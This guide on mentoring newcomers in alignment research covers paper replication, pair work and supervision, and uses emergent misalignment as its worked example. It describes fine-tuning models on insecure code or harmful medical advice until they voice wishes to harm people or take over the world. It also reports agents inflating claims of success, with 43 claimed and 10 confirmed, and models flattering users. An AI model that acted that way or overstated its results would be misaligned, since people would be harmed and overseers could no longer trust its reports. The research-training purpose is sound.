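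Once Hana has a number of her own, she should compare her core line by line with the paper's version. She'll often find details that the paper left out, and she may find contradictions. For seven of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. Her mentor should let her look earlier if she has been stuck on the same discrepancy for, say, two days.

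Starting from the original code makes sense if the real purpose of the project is the extension. Running that code unchanged is a useful check, but Hana will learn little from it, and she'll inherit any bugs. Rerunning code is also the part of replication that agents do best. Salunkhe and colleagues say recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning released code.

An AI assistant may have trained on the original code, so asking it to write the core of the method can amount to reading that code. If the point is for Hana to rebuild the method, she should treat the two the same way.

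### An example: emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on examples of code with security holes. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. The result has several features that make it good for Hana to replicate, including a short training run and a claim that fits in a sentence. But if she chooses the wrong model, she may spend two weeks looking for a bug that isn't there.

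Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs. A newcomer would naturally pick a much smaller model, such as one with eight billion parameters, and would probably not see the effect.

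They had more success with a different dataset. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on their main test. So Hana should first reproduce the effect with medical advice on a small open model. If that works, she will know that her training and testing code can detect the effect, and she can try insecure code on GPT-4o, if she can still fine-tune it, or on one of the two large open models.

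The medical version is easier partly because it is less surprising. The test includes questions about safety and harm, so a model trained to give dangerous medical advice may do badly on them even if it hasn't changed much in other ways. To reproduce the interesting part of the claim, Hana needs questions unrelated to health.

The training is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in the comparisons. Like Betley and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They made one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which takes 43 steps.

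- The same model before fine-tuning. Without this, Hana can't tell whether the odd answers are new.
- The same model after harmless fine-tuning, on secure code or sound medical advice. Almost any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour a little worse, so Schreiber and Goldstein define the effect as the difference between the insecure and secure versions. If 9% of answers are misaligned after insecure code and 2% after secure code, the effect is seven percentage points.
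- The same insecure code with an innocent explanation, for example that the user wants it for a class on security. In the original experiments this removed most of the effect, which suggests that the apparent intent matters more than the code.
- A second seed. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters showed a clear effect on one seed and no significant effect on the other.

Hana shouldn't expect the innocent explanation to bring the rate down to zero. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one later study found that models trained this way were still significantly more misaligned than the original model. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the ratings didn't consistently separate the two versions. If Hana's control comes out a little above zero, she should log it but needn't assume she has a bug.

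She should also choose her questions before she trains anything. The best-known result from the original work, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions. If Hana gets 6% on a broad set of questions, she may have matched the original result, even though her rate is far below 20%.

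She needs enough answers to detect a rate that low. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned and she collects 50, the chance that she sees no misaligned ones is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and she would need about 300 answers to bring it down to 5%. These figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question aren't, so in practice she should use more questions and not just more answers to each.

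After a few days her log might look like this, with invented entries.

| What Hana saw | Her guess | Her test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misaligned answers out of 50 after insecure code, on an eight-billion-parameter model | The model is too small for this dataset | Train the same model on bad medical advice |
| The fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions with code | The test prompts look too much like the training examples | Print one of each exactly as the model receives it |
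| The secure-code model is also slightly worse than the original | Any fine-tuning does some damage | Train both versions again with a second seed |
| The AI rater gives very low scores to nonsense | It confuses incoherence with malice | Rate coherence separately and read 50 answers by hand |

Reading the answers is worth the time. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI systems rate the same 100 completions, the systems' ratings agreed only moderately well.

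For her extension, Hana could save the model at several points during training and see whether it learns to give bad medical advice before it becomes misaligned on other topics. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in seven runs. In five of them, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. With medical advice, misalignment on their main test came too early for this to work. They don't report what happens if all the health questions are removed, so Hana might learn something new.

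In 2025, Turner and colleagues, including Nanda, took the same finding much further. They trained models on other kinds of narrowly harmful text and got a cleaner effect in much smaller models. Experiments now needed so much less compute that the team could investigate why a model becomes broadly misaligned when it could simply learn the narrow habit. According to Nanda, they found that a model can learn only the narrow habit, but that this solution is in some sense less efficient and less stable. Their work is a good example for a newcomer because reproducing the effect more reliably and with less compute was useful in itself, and it led to a question that the original paper hadn't answered.

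### How long it takes

Replications have usually taken much longer than people expected, although most of the good records predate capable AI agents. Rahtz reproduced a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind that trained an agent from human feedback instead of a programmed reward. He planned to spend three months on it as a side project, which he thought was a pessimistic estimate. It took eight months and cost about $850 in cloud computing, in addition to the free computing he got from his university.

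He spent most of his time debugging. Getting the method to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. One mistake in how he scaled the rewards and images delayed him by a couple of months, with no obvious sign of the cause. Near the end, he found that settings he had trusted worked only one time in three, so he had to repeat every run with several seeds.

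He also had to change how he worked. A run could take ten hours, and at first he would guess at the cause of a problem, start a run to check it and come back the next morning. He got much more done once he spent up to an hour thinking through the possible causes before each run, and kept a detailed log of his guesses. Before starting a run, he would ask how surprised he'd be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, thought of the likely reason, fixed that and asked again. Working this way is good practice in judging experiments, and a newcomer can do it without a mentor.

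Even so, Rahtz doubted that the project had been the best use of his time. His engineering had improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had mainly wanted to improve, had not. He thought he might have learned more about research from reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them. To improve both, he would have looked for an interesting paper with clean code and tried to extend it. This is one person's impression of one unusually fiddly project, but it is what you'd expect if people replicating a paper don't get to choose the idea themselves.

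The best measurement of how fast people replicate papers comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of whether AI agents can replicate papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to break its replication into a long list of requirements, and scored each attempt by the weighted share it met. Participants couldn't see the original code but got clarifications from the authors. Eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning also tried some of the papers, and they could use AI assistants.

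On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. Forty-eight hours is six working days, although it includes time when experiments ran unattended. A perfect score is an unrealistic standard, since the papers' original code often wouldn't have earned one. Still, if a capable researcher gets less than halfway through a paper in 48 hours, a newcomer with two weeks should attempt only one of its results.

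The people also started slowly. The AI model led at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it only after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people may have spent the first hours working to understand the paper. A mentor probably shouldn't worry if a newcomer has no results after a day.

The AI scores from that test are now well out of date, but nobody seems to have replaced them with a direct comparison. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, found no later results for it. Other tests suggest that agents have improved but still often fail:

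- Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Cost kept Claude, GPT and Gemini models out of the trial, so it probably understates what the best agents can do.
- *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) did test Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with an hour on one GPU for each attempt. They still had plenty of room to improve. Papers on language models were among the hardest, and newer papers were harder than older ones.
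- On PRBench, a test that uses physics papers, no agent reproduced a whole paper from start to finish, according to the review.

None of these tests timed a newcomer working with an agent, which is how most replications will probably happen from now on. An agent would surely have shortened Rahtz's eight months, but we don't know by how much. Agents' reports of success aren't reliable enough to replace Hana's checks. In the trial by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents claimed 128 successes. One of them claimed 43, but an audit confirmed only 10. As with a starter project, Hana should do the core of the method and the interpretation herself.

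### When the result does not replicate

A newcomer who can't reproduce a result usually assumes it is her fault, which is often but not always true. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code.

Psychology has a longer record of replications by students. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covers 176 of them from a ten-week graduate course at Stanford. Each student chose a published experiment, rebuilt it, registered the analysis in advance, collected new data and wrote a report. Two raters judged how well each replication had worked, and the overall success rate was 49%. The median effect was 0.61 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.28 in the replications.

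Some failures had identifiable causes, such as too few participants or people rushing through the study online, but in many cases, perhaps most, Boyce and colleagues couldn't tell why the result hadn't replicated. The students had generally expected their replications to succeed. Studies with larger effects replicated more often, as did those in which each participant experienced every condition. These are only correlations, but they support giving a newcomer a large effect to reproduce.

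The study didn't measure whether the students learned anything. Boyce and colleagues argue that replication lets students practise experiments in a supportive setting, and that the results are often more useful than those of experiments students design from scratch. Both claims are plausible, but a success rate for replications can't establish either. How much a student learns may not depend on whether the replication succeeds.

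After a replication fails, the published result can be more likely sound than not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the result is sound and a 50% chance that Hana's code is right. For simplicity, suppose also that she succeeds only if both are true. She then fails 60% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The result is sound but her code is wrong 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). So when she fails, there is a two-thirds chance (0.4/0.6) that the result is sound.

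Now suppose Hana tests her code until she is 95% sure of it, and the replication still fails. The same calculation puts the probability that the paper's claim is true at 0.8 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or about 17%. Testing her code, without any new experiment on the claim, has moved it from probably true to probably false, or at least true only under narrower conditions than the paper suggests. The numbers are invented, but they show why Hana should test her own code before drawing any conclusion about the paper.

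She can do this with a few checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

- Repeat the run with other seeds. If her results fall on both sides of the published number, there may be nothing to explain. In 76 of the agents' attempts, Salunkhe and colleagues found that the method was faithful but the result was too far off, and they couldn't separate mistakes from differences in seeds and hardware.
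- Test the authors' trained model, if they released it. If Hana's evaluation gives the published number on their model, her evaluation is probably fine and the problem is in her training.
- Try a case that ought to work. In the emergent misalignment project, this is the medical advice. If even that has no effect, the fault is probably hers.
- Run the original code. If it gives the published number, she can swap her own parts in one at a time until the result changes. If it fails too, she should check whether newer versions of the software behave differently before she suspects the paper.
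- Write to the authors with a specific question, such as whether they removed incoherent answers before calculating the rate. They are far more likely to answer that than a general request for help.

Sometimes neither side has made a mistake. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in most of the open models but did find one in GPT-4o, so their results narrow the original claim without refuting it. Hana's report should therefore say exactly what she ran and what she ruled out, such as "No effect from insecure code in one eight-billion-parameter model, using a test that did detect the effect of medical advice." That is useful to other researchers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that emergent misalignment doesn't replicate.

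She also has to decide when to give up, and psychologists have some evidence on this. In a 2024 follow-up, Boyce and others reported second attempts at 17 experiments that had failed to replicate. Five mostly or fully succeeded, perhaps because of larger samples or better checks that participants were paying attention. The team suggests stopping after one failure unless the first attempt had an obvious weakness. Similarly, the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020) describes repeats of disputed replications from a large psychology project. The results suggested that poor replication methods hadn't caused the original failures.

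But a newcomer's first attempt nearly always has an obvious weakness, so this rule shouldn't apply to Hana until she has finished the checks. Her mentor can then set a final deadline of two or three days. If she still can't explain the difference by then, she should write up the log and move on.

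## Pairing a newcomer with a senior researcher

When Hana replicates a paper, somebody already knows the answer. Her mentor now has a problem that nobody has solved. He is fine-tuning a chat model to correct users who state something false, because the original model too often agrees with them to be pleasant. He expected slow progress over 600 training steps. Instead, the share of false claims that the model corrects jumped from 60% to 90% within 50 steps and has hardly moved since. He could probably find out why by himself in an afternoon. If Hana joins him it may take a bit longer, but she'll see which explanation he checks first and hear why. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

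### A session step by step

No alignment group seems to have published a procedure for pairing. The one below is for a four-hour session with a break in the middle. It adapts Nanda's advice on learning from mentors and the modelling, coaching and fading that Collins and colleagues describe.

1. Choose a live task. The mentor should bring real work that he hasn't solved yet. If he already knows the answer, he'll perform a tidy version of the search and leave out the wrong guesses. Results also have to arrive during the session. That is easy in interpretability, where experiments often take minutes or even seconds, as Nanda points out in a comment on *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025). It is harder in the kind of work that Ethan Perez describes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), where a typical experiment may run overnight. In that case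 the pair can interpret last night's results and design the next run, or try an idea on a few dozen prompts in a chat window.
2. Decide who types. The mentor types for the first half hour, because it is his code and Hana needs to see how he works. After that she types as much as possible and he talks. If an AI agent writes the code, "typing" means instructing the agent, and both of them read what it wrote before they run it.
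3. Say what you expect before every result. Hana writes her guess down first, and then her mentor says aloud what he expects and why. If he goes first, she'll find that she agrees with him. He should also mention the ideas he considers and drops.
4. Switch roles every half hour or so, and switch the decisions along with the keyboard. When it's Hana's turn to lead, she proposes the next check and explains it. Her mentor objects only if she is about to waste more than, say, fifteen minutes. A wrong turn that costs less than that is cheap, and she'll remember it.
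5. Stop twenty minutes early and write down the decisions. Hana lists four or five, with the reason for each and what would have changed it. At least one should be something they decided not to do. Her mentor then corrects the reasons, which are wrong more often than the decisions.

Some tasks don't suit pairing. MIT Libraries' *Pair programming*, a guide for the libraries' software teams, recommends pairing for coding problems where someone needs help and for brainstorming ways to build something. It advises against pairing to get a change approved or present recent work, because one person ends up talking at the other.

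### Predicting the mentor's answer and restating his reasons

In a pairing session, Hana can often use Nanda's routine of predicting her mentor's answer and then restating the mentor's reasons. She should keep restating them until her mentor accepts her version, which Nanda calls one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. Perez similarly writes that the main thing is to build a strong mental model of what your mentor would say, including what they would criticise.

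For example, an hour into the session, Hana and her mentor might have tested the model on 200 false claims, and on 200 true ones to see whether it now disputes those too.

| | Corrects false claims | Disputes true claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 35% |

The result is ambiguous because the model disputes 90% of the false claims but also 35% of the true ones. Before her mentor comments, Hana writes, "He'll say it mostly worked, because 90 is much higher than 35. He'll want to add true claims to the training data. I'm 70% sure." Her mentor looks at the numbers for a while and says he doubts the model has learned anything about facts.

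Hana shows him her note and asks what he noticed that she didn't. "You compared 90 with 35, and I compared each number with the one above it," he says. "It argues more with everybody."

"So you think it's disagreeing at random," Hana says. He disagrees, because a model that did that would dispute true and false claims equally often. Hana tries again. "It could already tell them apart before training, and training only made it more willing to argue. So if I told the original model to be critical, I'd get roughly the same two rates." He says that's what he meant, although he hadn't thought of testing it with a prompt, and asks what she would conclude if the rates were different. "That training taught it something a prompt can't," she says. He says a bad prompt could also explain the difference, and suggests she try three.

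Hana's written prediction showed that she had compared the wrong pair of numbers, a mistake she can look for next time. Her first restatement revealed a misunderstanding that would have gone uncorrected if she had just nodded. Her second is better evidence that she understood, because she worked out a consequence her mentor hadn't mentioned. Mentors should be wary when a newcomer restates an idea using only the mentor's words.

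The odds are also consistent with her mentor's hunch. The odds that the model corrects a false claim rose sixfold, from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 9 (90 to 10), while the odds that it disputes a true claim rose about thirteenfold, from about 0.042 (4 to 96) to 0.54 (35 to 65). By this measure, the model has become slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. When Hana tries her three prompts on the original model, the best one gets it to correct 88% of false claims and dispute 33% of true ones, so the training has achieved little that a sentence of instructions couldn't.

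At the end of the session she writes the list.

| Decision | Reason | What would have changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test true claims before hunting for a bug | Very fast learning often means the model found a shortcut, and the test takes five minutes | An earlier bug in the same scoring code |
| Don't plot the scores at every training step | The plot would show when the change happened but not what the model learned | A slow change, or one that later reversed |
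| Compare with the original model plus a critical prompt | A prompt makes the model readier to argue without teaching it any facts | A version of the model that ignores such prompts |
| Stop the training run | A prompt does about as well | Far fewer disputes of true claims than with the prompt |

A session like this might produce a dozen predictions, and the experiments settle several of them within minutes. Hana therefore learns when her mentor's predictions were wrong as well as when her own were, which rarely happens in a weekly meeting.

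Hana can also practise restating between sessions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda said he often summarises a paper to a language model in his own words and asks for feedback. Because the models tend to flatter, he words the request to suggest that criticism would please him. This works for papers, but a model can't confirm that Hana has understood her mentor, because he knows things he has never written down.

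Nanda had mentored about 50 people by the time of that interview, but nobody seems to have compared newcomers who used either predicting or restating with newcomers who didn't.

### Other ways to share the work

Sitting at one screen is the most expensive way for Hana to learn from her mentor's decisions. There are three cheaper ones.

| Form | What Hana learns | What her mentor learns about her | When it suits |
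| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working on one screen | How he chooses the next step, and how her choices compare | How she thinks | An unsolved problem with quick experiments |
| Watching him work | Habits and tricks he wouldn't think to explain | Very little | Her first weeks, or work too urgent for her to lead |
| Review afterwards | Which of her choices he would have made differently | What she produced, but less about how | Once she can work alone for a few days |
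| Recorded sessions | What research looks like with the mistakes left in | Nothing | When no mentor is free, or many newcomers need the same lesson |

Newcomers can learn small tricks by watching a senior researcher work. Perez recommends pairing as a way to pick up keyboard shortcuts and similar tricks, and many of these together make implementation faster. In his list of what makes a collaborator successful, he gives implementation speed a weight of 45%, more than any other item. An hour of watching at a time is probably enough, because it's easy to follow what an expert is doing without being able to do it yourself.

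In a newcomer's first projects, her mentor should mostly review her decisions. Hughes and Perez distinguish between a quick early phase, when researchers want to know whether an idea has any promise, and a longer phase with expensive experiments and shared code. In the early phase, they advise discussing next steps often and skipping thorough code reviews. Careful review is worthwhile later, because one bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of experiments. Perez spends about three-quarters of his time in the quick phase, and a newcomer's first projects belong there too. Her mentor should still check a few raw inputs and outputs, since beginners' bugs often don't trigger an error. To see how she got to her results, he can ask for her log, including the experiments she decided against.

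Recordings of research in progress are rare, but Nanda published one in *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022). He trained a toy transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, to output the previous word in a text. This requires knowing the order of the words, but he left out the usual information about each word's position. He found that a two-layer model could learn the positions anyway. He kept the messy parts in the recording, including 15 minutes of debugging sudden spikes in the training error.

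A viewer later suggested the cause. Training code often raises the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, gradually over the first 100 steps and then holds it steady. To do this, it multiplies the full rate by the smaller of 1 and (step ÷ 100). Nanda's code apparently used the larger of the two, so the rate stayed at its full value for the first 100 steps and then grew, reaching ten times that value by step 1,000. That would explain why training went well for a while and then failed. A newcomer who watches an expert miss this learns that experts also lose time to one wrong word in their code, which a finished paper would never show her.

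She can also pause the video before each experiment and predict what he'll do, though she can't ask him why. Experts can also record themselves reading papers. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda talks for three hours about a paper he worked on, saying which parts he finds underrated, which waste time, and which he thinks do or don't replicate. He found this much easier than writing a paper. A team could also record its own pairing sessions for next year's newcomers, and ordinary call-recording software will produce a transcript as well.

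### What experiments on pair programming found

Software engineers have studied pairing much more than alignment researchers have. *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007) reports one of the largest experiments. The researchers hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for a day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. Each person or pair made changes to either the simpler or the more complex of two existing programs.

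Overall, pairs were not significantly faster or more accurate, and they used 84% more working time, because two people who each take 8% less time use 2 × 0.92 = 1.84 times as many hours. But the results depended heavily on experience. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis by a team that included three of the experimenters, breaks the results down by experience.

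| Pairs compared with individuals | Time taken | Total effort | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −8% |

The effect of pairing also depended on the program's complexity. On the simpler program, pairs finished 20% sooner but were no more accurate. On the complex one, they took about as long as individuals but got 48% more solutions right, and most of that benefit went to juniors. Juniors working alone on the complex program got only 34% right. Junior pairs improved on that by 149%, which works out at about 85%, compared with 81% for seniors working alone.

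The experiment didn't test pairing a newcomer with an expert, so it doesn't show that Hana should work with her mentor. Its junior pairs consisted of two juniors, and they did nearly as well as seniors. Since Hana is a junior researcher and research is complex, the results, if anything, support pairing her with another newcomer, which would take none of her mentor's time. The comparison between pairs and individuals is also less reliable than it looks, because the 99 individuals came from an earlier experiment and Arisholm and colleagues didn't decide at random who would work alone.

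The wider evidence is weaker. Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments from 2007 or earlier, most of them on students. On average, pairs finished 0.54 standard deviations sooner, and the quality of their work was slightly higher, by 0.33 standard deviations. Quality usually meant the number of tests passed or tasks solved correctly. But small studies with large benefits were suspiciously common, as you'd expect if disappointing ones went unpublished. When Hannay and colleagues added six hypothetical studies to balance the set, the effect on quality fell to 0.07. They warn that small studies may differ from large ones for other reasons, so 0.07 isn't a better estimate, but the drop shows that the 0.33 is fragile.

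Their explanation of why juniors benefit may be more useful to a mentor than these averages. Programmers who don't know a program tend to read it detail by detail and get lost, while experts start from its purpose and look up only the details they need. Having to justify their ideas to each other may push two juniors towards the expert's approach. Hannay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people solved problems better when they talked through their reasons, and several studies that attribute pairing's success to how much the partners talk. If that's right, Hana gains more from explaining than from listening, and a mentor helps more by explaining why he is doing something than by narrating it ("now I'm opening the results file").

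Pairs may also need time to get used to each other. In *Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level* (2005), Vanhanen and Lassenius had three teams of students work in pairs and two work solo on the same 400-hour project. The paired teams needed much more effort than the solo teams for the first tasks, but only slightly more for later ones. Five teams is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that one awkward session is a poor reason to stop pairing.

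All these experiments mainly measured how well people did set tasks while they worked together. A mentor wants to know whether someone who has paired for a month makes better decisions alone afterwards. The experiments didn't test that, although a field experiment that paired up sales staff comes closer. Most of the tasks also had right answers, and the programmers had no AI assistants. So the studies give a fair idea of how many hours pairing takes but little evidence about research judgment.

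*Research on Pair Programming by Professionals*, a practitioner's blog post about this evidence, gives a reasonable rule of thumb: senior developers should usually work alone, and people should pair when either of them is working on something unfamiliar. By that rule, juniors who have just joined a team would pair nearly all the time, and Hana's mentor would pair whenever a result surprises him.

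### Pairing in alignment teams

Some alignment researchers like pairing, but they have published little about how they do it. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, an older job advertisement, Anthropic asked for people who enjoy pair programming and added "we love to pair!" Anthropic later advertised for interpretability engineers who prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to long solo ones. A third Anthropic advertisement, for work on large-scale machine learning systems, also mentions enjoying pair programming. These advertisements were written to attract applicants, and they include nothing about how often people pair or whether new hires pair with senior staff.

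The more detailed accounts come from people who work with fellows. John Hughes was one of Perez's fellows at MATS in 2023 and kept working with him. Hughes and Perez recommend Tuple, a program that lets one person control another's computer during a video call with very little delay. They say they love it, so remote pairing is presumably a regular part of their work. But Perez usually has a weekly meeting with fellows, plus messages and extra calls when they ask for them. He also encourages them to meet their other collaborators without him and to organise their own coworking, so much of the pairing on such projects may be between newcomers, which is close to what Arisholm and colleagues tested.

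### How pairing goes wrong

Often the newcomer only watches. She nods along, the work goes smoothly, and at the end she couldn't do any of it herself. A mentor can spot this by asking himself when she was last wrong. If it was more than twenty minutes ago, she has probably stopped making guesses. He can fix this by giving her the keyboard and running nothing until she has written down a prediction. A hard problem also helps. People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, but Hannay and colleagues cite research in which they put in more when the task was complex or absorbing.

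The mentor may also take over the work, usually because he can see the answer and the newcomer is typing slowly. This is especially tempting in remote pairing, where he can take control of her cursor with one click. He should avoid choosing a task due that day. When she gets stuck, he can start with a question ("what would you expect to see if the data were fine?"), then tell her where to look, and give the answer only if neither helps. If he does take over, he can undo his change once it works and let her make it herself.

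Sometimes Hana's mentor can't say why he prefers one experiment to another, which doesn't necessarily make him a bad mentor. Nanda describes many of his own judgments as feelings, such as excitement at unexpected structure or unease about a hypothesis he would like to believe. When he feels uneasy, he tries to find the weak point, asks what he would see if it were a real flaw, and designs an experiment to check. Hana can help her mentor find the weak point by asking whether he would still distrust the graph if the effect were twice as large, if it held on a second model, or if the improvement had taken 500 steps instead of 50. When his answer changes, they have found part of the reason. If nothing changes it, she should write the hunch down as a forecast and check later whether it came true, since some hunches are just habits.

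The hardest failure to notice is a newcomer hiding her confusion. Perez tells the people he supervises that he tries hard to guess where they are stuck, often without success. He asks them to mention any doubts in their daily updates, and he counts asking for help "quickly and shamelessly" as part of being a fast researcher. Even so, one of his fellows commented that his collaborators routinely ask for too few meetings, so inviting people to speak up is evidently not enough. Asking "Does that make sense?" doesn't work either, because "yes" is the easy answer. The mentor should ask Hana to restate the point or make a prediction, which she can't do if she is lost, and he should say so when he is confused himself.

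A newcomer may also find it easier to admit confusion to someone less senior. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that people who had joined his team within the past six months could often mentor newcomers well and were more likely to have the time. They probably also remember what confused them. Hana could pair with one of these colleagues most weeks and save her mentor's afternoons for problems like the training run, where she needs to see how an experienced researcher decides what to check.

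## Supervising a newcomer over several months

Hana's mentor has chosen every problem she has worked on so far. In an apprenticeship, he first hands over the decisions that give faster feedback, and eventually the choice of problem too. One six-month version looks like this.

| Stage | Weeks | What Hana decides | What her mentor still decides | What shows she is ready for more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
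| Assigned problem | 1–3 | Which experiment to run next, and how | The question and the measure of success | She comes to meetings with a sensible next step, and her results hold up when he checks them |
| Research plan | 4 | The order of the experiments and the result that would end the project | Whether the plan is good enough to start | She points out its biggest weakness before he does |
| Continue or stop | 5–8 | What to recommend at the end of week 8 | Whether to follow her recommendation | She compares the project with a real alternative, even if she is fond of it |
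| Write-up | 9–16 | Which claims to make and what to leave out | Whether the team publishes it | A sceptical colleague finds no serious problem that she hasn't already raised |
| Her own problem | 17–26 | The question, and when to give up on it | Large costs, and anything risky to publish | She can set a starter project for somebody newer |

These signs of readiness mostly concern how Hana makes decisions, because one good result could be luck. If she handles one kind of decision badly, her mentor can take back those decisions and leave her the rest. Three months is probably only enough time for the first four stages and a written proposal for a problem of her own.

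Nobody seems to have tested this sequence against another, but fellowships use most of its parts.

### How MATS and Anthropic arrange it

MATS fits something like the first four stages into ten to twelve weeks. According to *Autumn 2026*, MATS's page for its current programme, fellows develop a research direction with their mentor, usually submit a research plan about midway, and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. MATS (2026) expects fellows to work with high autonomy by then. It selects fellows for the extension based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their submissions for the programme's two milestones.

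Ten weeks seems short. When MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows from its spring 2024 extension, they generally said that by the end of the main programme they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. These fellows had chosen to stay on, so others may have felt differently.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with their mentor. Fellows aim to publish something, such as a paper, and over 65% have done so.

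Anthropic's researchers also mentor a stream (a group of projects with a shared research agenda) at MATS. Fellows there get about a week to try out projects before ranking them. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones. These fellows therefore choose their problem much earlier than Hana does, but only from problems a mentor already likes, and the mentor still decides whether to continue. Other MATS streams divide the decisions differently. In one on cybersecurity benchmarks, fellows get an assigned direction and "significant tactical freedom", and in one on biosecurity, they can scope their own project if the mentor agrees.

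All of this is for fellows, who have a fixed end date and must apply to continue. Hana is a hire, so nobody will review her project in week 8 unless her mentor schedules a review.

### The research plan

Hana's project, which is also invented, is about why chat models sometimes stop following earlier instructions. For example, a user asks for answers in French, and twenty messages later the model goes back to English. Her mentor wants to know whether she can predict this from the model's activations before it happens. After three weeks of experiments, she knows enough to plan the rest of the project.

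MATS's instructions for its summer 2024 fellows, *Research Plan* (2024), are a useful template. MATS asked for two to five pages, which it estimated would take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a threat model (a way advanced AI could cause serious harm) and a theory of change (how the project might make that harm less likely). They also had to list the main ways the project could fail, the experiments and the planned outputs, and provide a timetable.

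Reviewers gave 60 of the 100 points for the threat model and theory of change. That makes sense for MATS, which designed the plan to resemble a grant application, but Hana's mentor has already decided why her problem matters. She can explain why in a paragraph, to check that she has understood him, and spend most of her time on the experiments. The most useful sentence in her plan is the one that commits her to dropping the idea if, by the end of week 8, her classifier doesn't beat a simple rule based on conversation length by ten percentage points.

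An impressive plan is weak evidence that the project will go well. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis apparently written for MATS, compares reviewers' scores for fellows' plans with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows. In three successive cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows, the rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The scores also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. Reviewers and mentors may have valued different things, and writing a plan could help a fellow think even if the score is mostly noise. But Hana's mentor will learn more from what she does when the plan stops working than from how impressive the plan is.

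### Deciding whether to stop

At the end of week 8, the simple rule makes the right prediction in 74% of conversations. Hana's classifier has gone from 70% to 73%, 75% and then 76% in successive weeks. She asks for two more weeks because the classifier has improved every time.

Hana asks her mentor for two more weeks on the classifier. He points out that the weekly gains have shrunk from three points to one and that she needs 84%, then asks what she would work on if she were starting today. Hana says the model mostly forgets when the user changes the subject. That morning she took 100 conversations in which it had forgotten and deleted the change of subject, and it forgot in only 35 of them. When she instead deleted a different message of about the same length, it forgot in 90. He asks why, given that result, she wants to keep working on the classifier.

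This pressure to abandon a failing direction may be the most valuable thing a mentor adds in a weekly meeting. Hana already had the better idea, but she had spent five weeks on the classifier and it was still improving. In an interview about how he chooses projects, Perez describes this as a common trap, in which a researcher continues a project because it is still making useful progress, though not fast enough. He finds it helps to have specific alternatives in mind, because he can then ask which project is better, and switching to something exciting is emotionally easier than admitting that something has failed.

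But he mostly advises junior researchers against working on two projects at once. Each project requires a fixed amount of reading, meetings and learning the code, and he suggests that a new researcher who spends 20 hours a week on one may achieve close to nothing. At 30 hours, perhaps ten are productive. These figures are rough illustrations, but they are a reason for Hana to explore alternatives in ways that take little time. She can write two pages about an alternative, discuss it with colleagues and, if they like it, pause her main project for a week to test it.

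The stopping rule in her plan also protects her from her mentor, who couldn't have quietly raised the target if he had stopped liking the idea in week 6.

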